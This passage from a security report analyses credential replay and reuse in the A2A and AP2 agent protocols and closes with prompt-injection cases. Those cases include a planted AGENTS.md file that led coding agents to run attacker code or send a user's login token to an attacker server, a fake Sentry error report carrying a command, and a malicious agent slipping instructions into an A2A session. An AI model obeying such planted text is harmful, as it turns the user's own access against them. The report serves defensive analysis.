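5. The hotel's agent authenticates the request and decides whether this caller may make it. It then answers directly or creates a task with its own ID.
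6. The hotel's agent may pause the task to ask for information or authorization.
7. The travel agent follows progress by asking repeatedly, keeping a connection open or receiving push notifications.
8. The hotel's agent attaches the confirmation and marks the task completed. After that, the task accepts no more messages.

Red Hat (2025) explains that A2A handles identity in the HTTP layer, not in the messages, and that a card must never contain the credentials themselves. This keeps the token out of the text a model reads and out of the stored task history, but it also leaves nothing in the message to tie it to its sender. An A2A message has no signature field, so the signed order from the Lisbon example would have to travel as ordinary content or through an extension. If the hotel's agent forwards an unsigned message to another program, that program cannot verify who wrote it.

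The specification allows agents to use the message ID to detect repeated messages, but doesn't require it. If the travel agent retries an order with the same ID, a hotel that doesn't check the ID may book two rooms. Checking IDs doesn't stop someone who has stolen the token, because they can write a new message with a new ID.

The rules for task IDs are stricter. An agent must show each client only the tasks that client is authorized to see, and must not reveal whether other tasks exist. Knowing a task's ID should not give access to it, as with MCP's state handles.

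### What the specification leaves open

| Matter | What the specification requires | What the implementer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The server authenticates every request | The kind of credential and how to issue it |
| Token lifetime | No limit | Minutes, days or no expiry |
| Token scope | The server applies its own authorization policy | How narrow each permission is |
| Repeated messages | Every message has an ID | Whether to check it |
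| Agent Card | The server makes one available | Whether to sign it and how to replace old copies |
| Approval during a task | The agent pauses and normally explains what it needs | What the approval covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it |
| Push notifications | The agent sends the agreed credentials, and the client checks the task ID | How to reject old or repeated notices |

Most of these gaps are deliberate. The A2A Project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* argues for treating remote agents as ordinary web applications, so that companies can keep using their existing security, monitoring and identity systems. This is reasonable because a bank and a restaurant need different token lifetimes, both can set them in a login service they already run, and a new security scheme would introduce new bugs.

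A company's poor security practices also carry over to A2A. The protocol accepts API keys and does not regulate how companies issue them, so a secret shared by every customer, as at ServiceNow, could satisfy the rule that a server must authenticate each request. Ordinary web security also focuses on individual requests, so it does not settle whether an approval covers what an agent does hours later.

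### A signed card can be out of date

*Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the AG2 agent framework, calls the card the client's only source of truth about a remote agent. Anyone who substitutes a false card can redirect the client's calls to another host or remove an authentication requirement. The card can also list the login service's addresses, so the client needs to know which service each credential belongs to, as in the MCP Python SDK case.

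To sign a card, the hotel's software leaves out the signature field and certain default values, then writes the rest in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces. Without this form, two programs might write the same card with different spacing, and the signature check would fail. The software then uses the hotel's private key to sign the text together with a short header that names the algorithm and the key. The client rebuilds the same text and checks the signature with the hotel's public key.

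The header may also give an address for the public key. A client that trusts any such address gains little from the signature, because an attacker can sign a false card with their own key and give that key's address. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's post from August 2026, says that a signature can show that a card came from a recognized signer. The client must therefore decide in advance which signers it recognizes.

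A server may sign its Agent Card, and a client should verify at least one signature before trusting a card, but the protocol requires neither. *Implement Agent Card Signing and Verification per Spec* (sokoliva, 2025) added signing and verification tools to the official Python SDK in December 2025, and a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation reports that both SDKs it covers now include them.

A correct signature also doesn't show that the card is current. Suppose that on 1 March the hotel signs a card that sends bookings to an outside supplier. On 1 June it changes supplier and publishes a new card. On 10 June the travel agent gets the March card from a registry that hasn't updated. The signature is valid because the hotel signed this exact text, so the travel agent sends the guest's details to a company the hotel no longer uses. Computer B had the same problem with an old packet in the 1978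 protocol.

The Agent Card has a version number but no expiry date field. A client that has received only an old card cannot detect that a newer one exists. The web server that delivers a card can specify how long clients should keep it, but the card's signature does not cover that instruction, so whoever serves an old copy can set it.

A client can reduce the risk by fetching the card from the hotel's own domain before a sensitive task and refusing any version older than the latest it has seen. The hotel can also revoke the signing key, since clients must not use revoked keys to verify cards. But clients have to learn of the revocation, and a chain that signs the cards of 40 hotels with one key has to sign all 40 again. An expiry date inside the signed text would be simpler.

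### Approvals in the middle of a task

An agent sometimes discovers partway through a task that it needs permission, for example to call another service or delete something. It can then mark the task "authorization required" and normally has to explain what it needs. The client can ask a person, supply the authorization itself, negotiate or refuse. If the client is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain. The person who finally decides may therefore be relying on a description that several agents have rewritten.

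By default, the approval goes directly to the agent that asked for it, outside the A2A conversation, so that agent can resume work without waiting for a message from the client. The two sides can agree to send the credential inside A2A messages instead, but then every agent along the chain can see it. The A2A Project recommends tying such a credential to the agent that requested it and encrypting anything sensitive. MuleSoft, which sells integration software, documents an example in which the access token travels inside the message.

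AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the specification does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY promotes its own identity system to fill this gap, but its description is accurate. A paused task's status contains a state, an optional message and an optional time, with no separate fields for the limits of an approval.

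Suppose a guest has booked the nights of 12, 13 and 14 May and wants to leave a day early. At 10:00 the hotel's agent pauses the task and asks for permission to cancel the last night, and the guest agrees. At 16:00, still in the same task, the agent finds that the rate requires a three-night stay. It decides to cancel the whole booking and make a new one.

If the agent recorded only that the task was authorized, it cancels all three nights without asking. This is credential reuse, because the agent applies a valid approval to a different purpose. It can happen without an attacker, although hidden instructions in a later message could exploit the same gap. If the agent instead recorded "cancel the night of 14 May, once, before 10:15", the approval doesn't cover the later action and the agent has to ask again.

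To withdraw an approval, the client can ask to cancel the task, but the protocol does not guarantee that this will succeed. Even if it does, a token issued by another company's login service stays valid until it expires or that service revokes it.

### Push notifications

For a long task, the travel agent can register a web address where the hotel's agent sends updates. The hotel's agent is then the caller, and the travel agent has to authenticate it. The travel agent can specify a credential that the hotel's agent must include in these calls. If every task has its own credential, a stolen one works for only that task.

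Repeated notices are normal because the hotel's agent must try to deliver each update at least once and may retry if it gets no acknowledgement. Suppose it reports that the booking is complete, the acknowledgement gets lost, and it sends the notice again. The second notice does no harm if the travel agent only updates its records. But if the travel agent also orders an airport taxi each time it receives a "completed" notice, it will order two taxis for the same guest.

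An attacker who copies a notice, perhaps from a log, and resends it can cause the same problem deliberately. If the notice carries an ordinary bearer credential, the copy contains everything needed to pass authentication. Checking the task ID doesn't help while the travel agent still expects news of that task. An old notice could also make a task look unfinished after it has ended.

Cybersecurity Notes, a third-party summary of the project's guidance, lists signed tokens and mutual TLS among the ways to authenticate the sender, and advises guarding against replay. A status update has no unique ID of its own and its timestamp is optional, so strict protection requires the sender to sign each notice along with a time and a nonce.

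A simpler method is to treat the notice only as a prompt to check the task. The travel agent asks the hotel's agent for the current state through its own authenticated connection, and acts only if that state is new. A replayed notice then causes one extra request. The travel agent still has to record that it has ordered the taxi, because two copies of the notice can arrive close together.

The hotel's agent should also check the registered address before sending anything there, because it could point inside the hotel's own network.

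### Two studies from 2025

The most direct criticism of A2A's permissive rules came from three researchers in Israel. In July, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*, objected that A2A set no strict limit on token lifetime, allowed overly broad permissions and had no way to obtain the user's consent before sharing sensitive data. They proposed seven changes, including:

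- Tokens for sensitive operations that last between 30 seconds and five minutes
- Permissions as narrow as one payment to one hotel on one date
- A task state that stops work until the user consents

They suggested that tokens expire after one use or after a set time, but only the first option prevents replay. They also recognized that people who see too many prompts stop reading them, so they would let one approval cover a list of payments, such as $1,000 for a hotel, $500 for a flight and $50 for a taxi. That seems a sensible compromise, provided the agent cannot add to the list.

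The July paper bases its arguments on earlier research and disclosed flaws in other products. Its only experiment tested prompt injection in a general workflow tool. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, November 2025) compares A2A with two alternatives. The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) is a simpler web-based design, and CORAL coordinates agents through a server and handles payments on a blockchain. The researchers attacked CORAL's official server and an ACP implementation they built themselves. They assessed A2A from published literature and did not test it.

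| | CORAL | ACP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers examined | Official server | Their own simulation | Literature |
| Connecting with a wrong key | Worked in all 50 trials | Impersonation worked in several trials | No test, rated vulnerable |
| Connecting under an invented agent name | Worked in all 50 trials | No test reported | No test, rated vulnerable |
| Replaying a message | Failed in every trial | Worked | No test, rated vulnerable |

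The CORAL results are the strongest because they come from real code. The server accepted anyone who had a session ID, even with a wrong key, so the ID worked as a bearer token. To prevent this, the server must check the key and refuse agents that are not part of the session. Running 50 trials adds little certainty, since software that skips a check once will usually skip it every time.

CORAL's server rejected replayed messages because each message had to belong to a live, registered connection, and the researchers sent their copies from outside one. The result does not show that the server would reject a second copy sent within a live, registered connection.

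The ACP results are weaker evidence about the protocol itself, because the researchers deliberately made their simulation check signatures only partially, to imitate a careless deployment. The tests show what can happen when signature checks are optional and someone skips them. The paper recommends requiring signatures on every message, which would stop tampering but not replay.

The paper gives A2A the worst overall score, 12 points against 9 for ACP and 7 for CORAL. This ranking is unreliable because it compares test results with opinions from the literature, and because its totals don't match the full matrix. For CORAL, the summary counts five confirmed and four partial weaknesses, but the matrix shows four confirmed and seven theoretical ones.

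The paper also quotes a success rate for replay attacks, citing *Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Kong, Peng and colleagues, 2025). That study tested whether agents accept deceptive web links. Its matching number, 66.1%, is the average success rate across 11 kinds of deceptive link, so it is not evidence about replay.

### What version 1.0 changed

Both studies came out before version 1.0, which addresses some of their criticisms. Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, a copy of the project's summary, lists verification of card signatures, support for mutual TLS and a field that tells clients when a login requires PKCE. As long as the server requires mutual TLS, both programs must prove that they hold a private key, so a thief who copies only a token from a request header cannot connect.

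Cards can now be signed, but signing is optional, so the criticism that they are unsigned is only partly true. The same correction applies to *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft standard from February that criticized existing A2A implementations for not cryptographically verifying an agent's identity. The official Python SDK had by then included signature verification for two months. The draft also objected that cards reveal all of an agent's capabilities. An agent can now reserve the details for an extended card, which it shows only to authenticated clients.

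An agent's card can now state separate security requirements for each skill, so a hotel could set stricter requirements for cancelling a booking than for checking availability. The authorization pause resembles the consent state that Louck and colleagues proposed, but the agent decides when to use it, and another program can give the approval. Implementers still choose how long tokens last, and the protocol still does not require them to sign messages or check for duplicates. A separate protocol now covers payments and uses signed authorizations.

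Older clients may not get the protocol's newer protections. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent must treat a request without a version header as version 0.3, not as the latest version. An agent can support both versions at once, so an operator who wants the newer protections to apply to every caller has to stop accepting version 0.3.

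## The Agent Payments Protocol: valid signatures on reused payment orders

An A2A message has no signature field, so a hotel that takes a booking through A2A alone may struggle to prove later what the guest agreed to pay. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds that proof for purchases through mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorized an agent to buy or pay. Google introduced AP2 in September 2025. In April 2026 it released version 0.2 and, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. The alliance is drawing on AP2 for its own work on agent payments (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

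A mandate, like any signed message, stays valid when somebody presents it again, so the user pays twice if the companies handling the payment process it twice.

### Five roles in one purchase

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles, although one company can play several of them. In the Lisbon example, they could look like this:

| Role | In the Lisbon booking | Main duty |
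|---|---|---|
| Shopping Agent | The travel agent program | Puts the booking together and drafts the mandates |
| Trusted Surface | A confirmation screen on the user's phone | Shows the user the mandates and signs them after the user consents |
| Merchant | The hotel | Signs the checkout and verifies the Checkout Mandate |
| Credential Provider | The user's digital wallet | Verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token |
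| Merchant Payment Processor | The hotel's card processor | Checks that the payment token is for this checkout |

The Trusted Surface must not use a language model. The other roles may, but they must use ordinary code for verification. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model involved in a purchase as a potential attacker.

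There are two mandates because the hotel and the wallet need different information. The Checkout Mandate proves to the hotel that the travel agent may buy these particular items. The Payment Mandate proves to the wallet, the card network and the processor that the travel agent may pay for them. It names the payee, the amount and the card, but identifies the purchase only by a hash, so the wallet need not receive details of what the user bought.

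### Buying with the user present

1. The travel agent puts together a booking and the hotel signs it. This signed checkout lists one room on 12 May for 140 euros.
2. The travel agent picks a card from the wallet, drafts both mandates and sends them to the confirmation screen.
3. The screen shows the user the booking and the payment. The user approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the screen signs both mandates.
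4. The wallet verifies the Payment Mandate and returns a payment token.
5. The travel agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the hotel, which compares the mandate with the checkout it signed.
6. The processor checks the token against the checkout and takes the payment. The hotel and the processor each return a signed receipt.

AP2 calls these mandates closed because each authorizes one specific purchase. Both contain the hash of the checkout that the hotel signed. If somebody attaches the 140-euro Payment Mandate to a 900-euro booking, the hashes differ and the payment fails. A different booking for 140 euros fails too. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 works with, requires the Checkout Mandate to contain the hotel's signature as well, so the signature on the mandate also covers the hotel's.

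The hash does not reveal a repeat. If somebody presents the same two mandates again for the same checkout, all the hashes still match.

### Buying with the user absent

The user might instead want the travel agent to book as soon as a price drops, and so approves open mandates, which set limits without naming a specific purchase. These might allow one night in May, at either of two hotels, for at most 150 euros. The confirmation screen signs them and the user leaves. When the travel agent finds a room for 140 euros, it writes the closed mandates, signs them with its own key, and sends them along with the open ones. The hotel and the wallet check the purchase against the limits, and must refuse it if they find a limit they don't recognize.

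Every open mandate must include the travel agent's public key. This makes it sender-constrained, because a thief who copies it cannot sign a matching closed mandate. Each closed mandate also contains a hash of its open mandate, so nobody can pair it with a more permissive open mandate.

Some limits work only if the verifier keeps records. A user can allow repeated purchases up to a total budget, and the wallet must add up what the travel agent has spent. With a budget of 300 euros, two bookings at 140 euros pass, and a third fails because it would bring the total to 420. But if the mandate allows cards from two wallets that don't share their totals, each wallet could approve two bookings, for 560 euros in all. Implementers also need to be careful with units, because AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in whole cents but its documentation gives 100.50 as an example.

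### The eBay study of the 2025 version

Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) examined the first version of AP2 in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*. They argued that a payment order can pass every signature check and still be misused, because agents retry, run tasks in parallel and leave copies of mandates in logs.

The 2025 version of AP2 had a Cart Mandate for purchases with the user present, an Intent Mandate for purchases without the user, and a Payment Mandate that told card networks an agent was involved. It listed risks that each company would have to manage, including matching a mandate to the right merchant and the delay between creating a payment token and using it.

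Lan and colleagues describe two main kinds of misuse:

- **Same context:** a valid mandate arrives again at the same merchant for the same task, before it expires. An attacker may have copied it from a log, or the agent's own software may be stuck in a retry loop.
- **Another context:** somebody redirects a mandate from the task or merchant it was meant for to a different one.

The paper calls both replay. Under this report's definitions, misuse in another context is credential reuse, because it can succeed the first time anyone presents the mandate.

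The proposed defence is a verifier that stands between agents and merchants and makes four checks in order:

1. Is the signature valid?
2. Is the mandate recent enough?
3. Does the request match the context in the mandate?
4. Is the nonce new?

For the third check, the signed mandate contains a hash of its intended context:

H = SHA-256(task ID ‖ agent ID ‖ merchant ID ‖ scope)

The symbol ‖ means that the verifier joins the values into one string. The verifier computes a hash in the same way from the request it received, using the agent's authenticated identity and the merchant the request is going to. If a mandate for the Lisbon hotel arrives in a request to pay a car rental company, the merchant IDs differ, so the hashes differ and the verifier rejects the request.

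For the fourth check, the verifier looks up the nonce and records it in a single indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies that arrived at the same moment could both find the nonce unused. Because the verifier checks the context before the nonce, a misdirected copy fails before its nonce is recorded. It therefore does not use up the mandate, and the real purchase can still go through.

### What the simulation measured

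The researchers compared the full verifier with three weaker ones:

| Checks made | Repeat in the same context | Use in another context |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry | Accepted | Accepted |
| Signature, expiry and context | Accepted | Refused |
| Signature, expiry and nonce | Refused | Accepted |
| All four | Refused | Refused |

The baseline, which checked only signatures and expiry, stopped none of the attacks. The full verifier stopped all of them with no false alarms. It took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 transactions a second. Checking the signature, which any verifier has to do, took about 2.5 milliseconds of that, so the two added checks took roughly 1.2 milliseconds.

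This was a simulation with a mock merchant. The researchers built the baseline without the checks that would have caught the attacks, so its 0% was certain in advance. The 100% was nearly as predictable, because the software was designed to refuse every repeated nonce. The table is more useful than the percentages because it shows that neither of the two added checks can replace the other.

Lan and colleagues describe the baseline as the 2025 specification exactly as written. That seems fair for repeats, because they found no rule that a verifier must accept a mandate only once. It is less fair for misdirected mandates, because under the 2025 text mandates "must be accurately matched to the intended merchant". The text did not define how, but a careful company would have compared the names. They also present their verifier as compatible with existing mandates, but the sample mandates published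 in 2025 list no context hash, so somebody would have had to add one before the user signed.

### A mandate with a 300-second window

Suppose the verifier accepts a mandate for 300 seconds after its timestamp and keeps each nonce for 300 seconds after its first use. The same mandate arrives three times:

| Time since signing | Age | Context | Nonce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Pass | Pass | New | Accepted, and the verifier keeps the nonce until 310 seconds |
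| 40 seconds | Pass | Pass | Already used | Refused as a repeat |
| 320 seconds | Too old | Not reached | Not reached | Refused as expired |

The signature is valid every time the mandate is presented. By 320 seconds, the verifier has deleted the nonce and can no longer use it to detect a replay, but the age check rejects the mandate.

Allowing for inaccurate clocks can leave a period when neither check stops a repeat. Lan and colleagues suggest a tolerance of about five seconds. The verifier would then accept the mandate until it was 305 seconds old, but if the mandate was first used at two seconds, the nonce record would disappear at 302, leaving three seconds in which a repeat would succeed. The verifier can prevent this by keeping each nonce until the mandate is too old to pass the age check, including the tolerance.

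At 10,000 purchases a second with a 300-second window, the verifier must store 3 million nonces at any time. The paper reports a peak of about 12 megabytes for this window, but the test lasted only ten seconds, so the verifier never held more than about 100,000 nonces. That is about 120 bytes each, so 3 million would take about 360 megabytes. One server can hold that easily, but the 100% result also depends on every copy of the verifier sharing one up-to-date list.

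A short window suits closed mandates, which the travel agent can sign moments before using them. An open mandate may last for days. To limit how often an agent uses one, a verifier needs to keep a record of its uses until the mandate expires.

### Honest retries

The repeated request at 40 seconds might be a legitimate retry after a lost reply. A retry can be identical to an attacker's copy, and the eBay verifier rejects both.

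The refusal prevents a second charge, but the travel agent may then get a new mandate and book a second room. The outcome is worse if the hotel's system is down when the verifier forwards the request. The verifier has already recorded the nonce, so the mandate can't be used again even though no booking exists. The travel agent gets the same refusal whether or not the user has a room. The paper reports no false alarms, but it counts repeats from a misconfigured scheduler as attacks.

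The remedy is the purchase identifier described in the first section, which payment companies call an idempotency key. The server stores the key with the details of the request and, later, with the outcome. It then has four possible responses:

- If the key is new, it processes the purchase.
- If it has already finished a purchase with that key and the same details, it returns the original result and charges nothing.
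- If the first attempt is still running, it tells the client to wait.
- If the key is known but the details have changed, it refuses.

Lan and colleagues mention idempotency keys and nonce lists together as ways to enforce single use, but the two differ when an honest client sends a request twice. A server that relies on a nonce list alone refuses the second request, while a server that uses an idempotency key returns the booking confirmation. With an idempotency key, the server must also check that the caller made the original request, because otherwise an attacker who resends a copied request could receive the guest's booking details.

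In AP2, the hash of the signed checkout would be a convenient key because it stays the same when the travel agent retries and changes with every new checkout.

### What version 0.2 changed

The second version replaced the Cart and Intent Mandates with the closed and open forms described above. It closes most of the gaps that allowed reuse across contexts, but does less to prevent repeated use.

| Misuse | 2025 version | Version 0.2 |
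|---|---|---|
| Attaching a payment to another checkout | A link between the mandates, with merchant matching left as a risk | Both mandates must contain the hash of the same signed checkout |
| Using a stolen advance authorization | An expiry time, but no agent key among the listed contents | Open mandates must contain the agent's key |
| Presenting one closed mandate twice | No single-use rule | The hotel must compare the mandate with its latest checkout |
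| Making several purchases with one open mandate | No single-use rule | The agent must wait for a rejection before trying again, and payment companies may refuse overlapping mandates |

Comparing the mandate with the latest checkout works much like challenge and response. The hotel creates a new signed text for each purchase and waits for a mandate that contains the hash of that text. The hotel rejects a repeated mandate if it has marked that checkout as complete, but accepts the mandate if it keeps no such record.

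The example closed mandates in AP2's documentation contain an audience and a nonce, but neither appears in the tables of mandate fields. The expiry time of a closed mandate is optional. AP2 leaves part of the signature check to a separate draft standard, and its own verification steps do not include storing nonces. A nonce list like the one in the eBay study would therefore still be useful.

### Two rooms from one permission

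Version 0.2 has a harder problem, which its documentation calls double spend. Suppose the user has approved one night at either of two hotels. The travel agent signs a closed mandate for the first hotel at 140 euros and another for the second at 145, both within the limits. Each mandate has its own checkout hash and nonce, so checking for reused nonces would not catch the double spend, and neither hotel can see the other's booking. Detecting it requires a record of how often the travel agent has used the open mandate.

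AP2 requires the travel agent not to use the permission again until it has a signed receipt showing that the first attempt failed. Ordinary code has to enforce this rule, and the language model must not be able to alter the receipts. Wallets, card networks and processors "MAY reject" overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

The only mandatory check therefore runs in software belonging to the party that AP2 treats as a potential attacker. The check can still stop a manipulated model if the code that holds the signing key is properly separated from the model, but it can't stop someone who controls the travel agent's server. Requiring the wallet to block the second payment would be a stronger rule, because the wallet releases the payment tokens.

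The rule also makes lost replies harder to handle. If the first hotel's receipt never arrives, the travel agent is not allowed to try the second hotel, because the first booking might have succeeded. The safest option is to resend the same closed mandate to the first hotel, which should reply with the original receipt.

Payments in digital currency can enforce single use in the program that keeps the currency's balances. AP2's samples include purchases through x402, a scheme for paying online services. In its original form on Ethereum-compatible networks, x402 uses the ERC-3009 standard, under which the payer signs a transfer with a start time, an end time and a random nonce. The program records the nonce when it moves the money and rejects any later transfer from that payer with the same nonce. This check does not depend on the merchant, and the record never expires. Card payments have no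 single program that handles every transfer. Even with x402, an agent can sign two transfers with different nonces, and a merchant that delivers before the money moves needs its own record of which payments it has already honoured.

### Replay among 48 threats

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), from Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit, published a broader analysis of version 0.2 in August. *Beyond the Mandate* lists 48 threats across five ways of arranging the agents and their tools, and rates eight of the threats high in at least one arrangement. Mandate replay scored below the 7.0 out of 10 needed for a high rating, with 6.3 when one agent handles the purchase and 6.7 when several do.

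Each score is the average of a conventional severity rating and a count of features typical of agents, such as autonomy, memory and unpredictability. The average is then multiplied by 0.97 because nobody has yet observed these attacks in real deployments.

| Threat | Conventional severity | Agent features | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate replay, one agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Mandate replay, several agents | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
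| Misleading content before signing | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 |

Replay has the higher conventional severity, at 8.9, which would count as high by itself. It ends up in the medium band, at 6.3, because it depends less on how a language model behaves. The lower score does not mean that replay would do less damage, which matters to an operator deciding what to fix first. The score rises with several agents because they can all use one authorization at the same moment, before any of them receives a receipt.

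One researcher assigned the original scores. Eight independent raters then assessed a sample of 25 threats, and their ratings led to the same severity band in 111 of 120 cases. The scores seem reproducible, but they are judgements about possible attacks. No complete public AP2 deployment existed, so the team built its own test system. The five attacks the team demonstrated covered the eight high-rated threats but not mandate replay.

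Two of the demonstrations involve problems covered in earlier sections. In one, the travel agent accepts a seller that supports only the 2025 version of AP2, and the purchase loses the newer protections without anyone noticing. The agent doesn't check that the protocol identifier the seller advertises exactly matches the one it expects. If the two don't match, the agent should stop rather than fall back to the older version.

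In the other, one wallet service handles payments for many merchants and stores its payment tokens without recording which merchant each belongs to. A merchant with a legitimate account can then obtain a token meant for a competitor's customer. The service is a confused deputy. It can prevent this attack by storing the merchant's identity with each token and comparing it with the caller's.

### A valid mandate for the wrong purchase

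Aviv and colleagues' main conclusion is that a new, correctly signed mandate can still misstate what the user wanted. In their example, a user asks for one camera for no more than $50. The seller claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of headroom. The shopping agent relies on this claim and drafts an open mandate with a maximum of $80 and no restriction on who receives the money. A second agent should have caught the difference, but an earlier update had loosened its instructions. The user sees no warning, accepts the explanation about headroom and approves the mandate. The seller then charges $80 for the camera.

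The mandates are new, the agent uses them once, both contain the right checkout hash, and the price is within the signed limit, so neither a nonce list nor a context hash would help. Lan and colleagues recognize that their own verifier also cannot stop a manipulated agent from obtaining a valid mandate for the wrong purpose. Such manipulation usually relies on prompt injection, the subject of the next section.

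AP2 uses the limits in an open mandate to cap the loss from an agent's bad decisions. This protects the user if the signed limits are right, but the agent drafts them. In the camera example, the manipulation happens during drafting, so the mandate still caps the loss, but at $80.

Aviv and colleagues propose that the confirmation screen should show the exact maximum, flag a mandate that doesn't restrict the payee, and reject a maximum above the user's own limit. The last check requires the $50 limit the user stated. A figure supplied by the shopping agent may already be wrong, so the user would have to enter the limit on the screen directly.

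## Prompt injection against agents that hold valid credentials

Prompt injection can cause a valid credential to be used against its owner in two ways. Planted text may get the agent to give the credential to someone else, or to use it to make the harmful request itself, as the shopping agent did when it drafted an $80 mandate for a $50 camera.

When a credential is stolen, the thief usually presents it from a different machine and may not have the matching private key, and a service can detect either sign. Revoking the credential also ends the thief's access. In a prompt injection attack, the agent itself makes the harmful request from its usual machine with its usual key, so those signs are absent. Replacing the token doesn't stop the attack, because the agent will use the new one the same way for as long as the injected text stays in its context.

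### A planted file in a Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes both outcomes. The company, which monitors AI agents for its customers, had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The agent was following a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder. Developers put files with that name in a project folder to tell coding agents how to work there, and the agents treat the contents as instructions.

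In *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, Markovic (2026) describes a planted 13 KB file that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Markovic explains that the file's length and dull tone helped the attack, because agents refuse a short request to install a package.

Nobody knows how the file got there, but a website could have saved it. Forever Security built a page that saves such a file to the Downloads folder without a click. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save files there by default and only show a notification, while Brave showed a prompt first.

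The attack also works only if someone starts an agent in that folder. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers do so. But in its executive summary, the company claims only that half of the companies had employees using coding assistants at all. That is a much weaker claim, so the figure is hard to rely on.

The researchers then tested the customer's file on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and wrote a similar file of their own for Anthropic's Claude Code.

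| Agent | What the agent did | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Ran the program that the file specified | More than 90% |
| Claude Code | Redirected its own connection, which exposed the user's login token | About 50% |
| Claude Code | Ran the researchers' code within the same session | About 20% |

The first two figures come from Markovic and the third from KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). Most of the Codex runs used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine.

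Press coverage omits the number of runs, so these percentages are rough. If the redirection worked in 10 of 20 runs, for example, the true rate could plausibly be between 27% and 73%. The accounts also differ on what the 50% measures. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) applies it to running code, not to the redirected connection. The file for Claude Code was only a test, and *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) notes that it never appeared on a customer's computer.

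### How the login token got out

Claude Code sends its requests to Anthropic's model with the user's OAuth token attached. In their file, the researchers asked the agent to save a small settings change, which they described as a company's internal gateway. After that, the agent sent its requests and the token to the researchers' server. According to KIberblick, the researchers then presented the token to Anthropic's service, which treated them as the user.

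This is credential reuse because only the token's holder had changed. In the MCP Python SDK flaw, a client also sent valid credentials to the wrong address, but it did so because its code accepted misleading login details. Here, planted text led a model to change the address.

The program around the model attached the token automatically, and the model changed only the destination. Hiding the token from the model or searching its output for secrets would not have prevented the theft, because the model did not have to read the token or write it anywhere. A fixed list of addresses that may receive the token would have prevented it, as long as the agent could not edit the list.

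A server that receives the redirected requests can also answer in place of the real model. KIberblick explains that in the next session it could send back commands for the agent to run. If the user replaces the token without first reversing the changed setting, the agent sends the new token to the attacker as well.

A stolen key for an AI service can expose more than the victim's account. *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (Zorz, 2026) describes a lab test by the security company Darktrace. Darktrace's researchers used stolen keys to steer Claude Code by way of its memory stores and extracted a 1 GB file through Anthropic's own API. A company that uses Claude has to allow traffic to that API, so a rule against unfamiliar addresses would probably have missed the theft.

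Agents can also leak secrets without any change to their settings. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports tests in which instructions hidden in a project's setup guide led agents to send sensitive data to outside servers in up to 85% of cases. The data came from local files, where many developers also keep API keys.

### What the vendors could change

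Forever Security writes that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows an instruction file is working as designed. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports that neither company had responded publicly by 2 November. Both companies already advise users to start agents in the project's own folder.

In an earlier, related report, NVIDIA showed that a compromised code library could write a malicious AGENTS.md file. OpenAI concluded that this added no significant risk beyond that of the compromised library itself. That reasoning does not cover the Downloads folder, where a web page can save a file without first compromising any software on the computer.

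The "nothing to patch" claim is too strong. A vendor can't make an agent ignore instruction files without breaking a feature developers want, but it can limit what those files can change. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had released three patches in six months for attacks through configuration files. Anthropic could similarly stop Claude Code from sending a login token to any address the user has not approved outside the conversation.

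Claude Code asks for approval before a change like the one in the test, and KIberblick credits this prompt with stopping the attack half the time. Markovic adds that the agent often refuses suspicious changes by itself. Users who approve everything automatically give up the approval prompt and depend entirely on the model to refuse.

### When the agent makes the request itself

In the Codex test, the attacker did not need a credential because Codex ran the program with the user's own access to the computer. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes a similar attack through Sentry, a service that collects software error reports. The security company Tenet planted a fake error report containing a command. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetched the report through MCP and ran the command. Tenet says the attack worked 85% of the time and affected Claude Code,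 Codex and the coding tool Cursor. The agent was allowed to read the reports and run commands, so every access check passed.

A planted file or error report can't adapt to the agent's reaction, but another agent can. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this over A2A with an attack it calls agent session smuggling. The team built a financial assistant, which served the user, and a malicious research assistant, which supplied market news. An attack ran as follows:

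1. The user asks the financial assistant for news about the AI market.
2. The financial assistant passes the request to the research assistant and opens a session.
3. Before answering, the research assistant sends questions or extra instructions in the same session.
4. The financial assistant answers the questions or carries out the instructions.
5. The research assistant returns a normal news summary, which the financial assistant shows the user.

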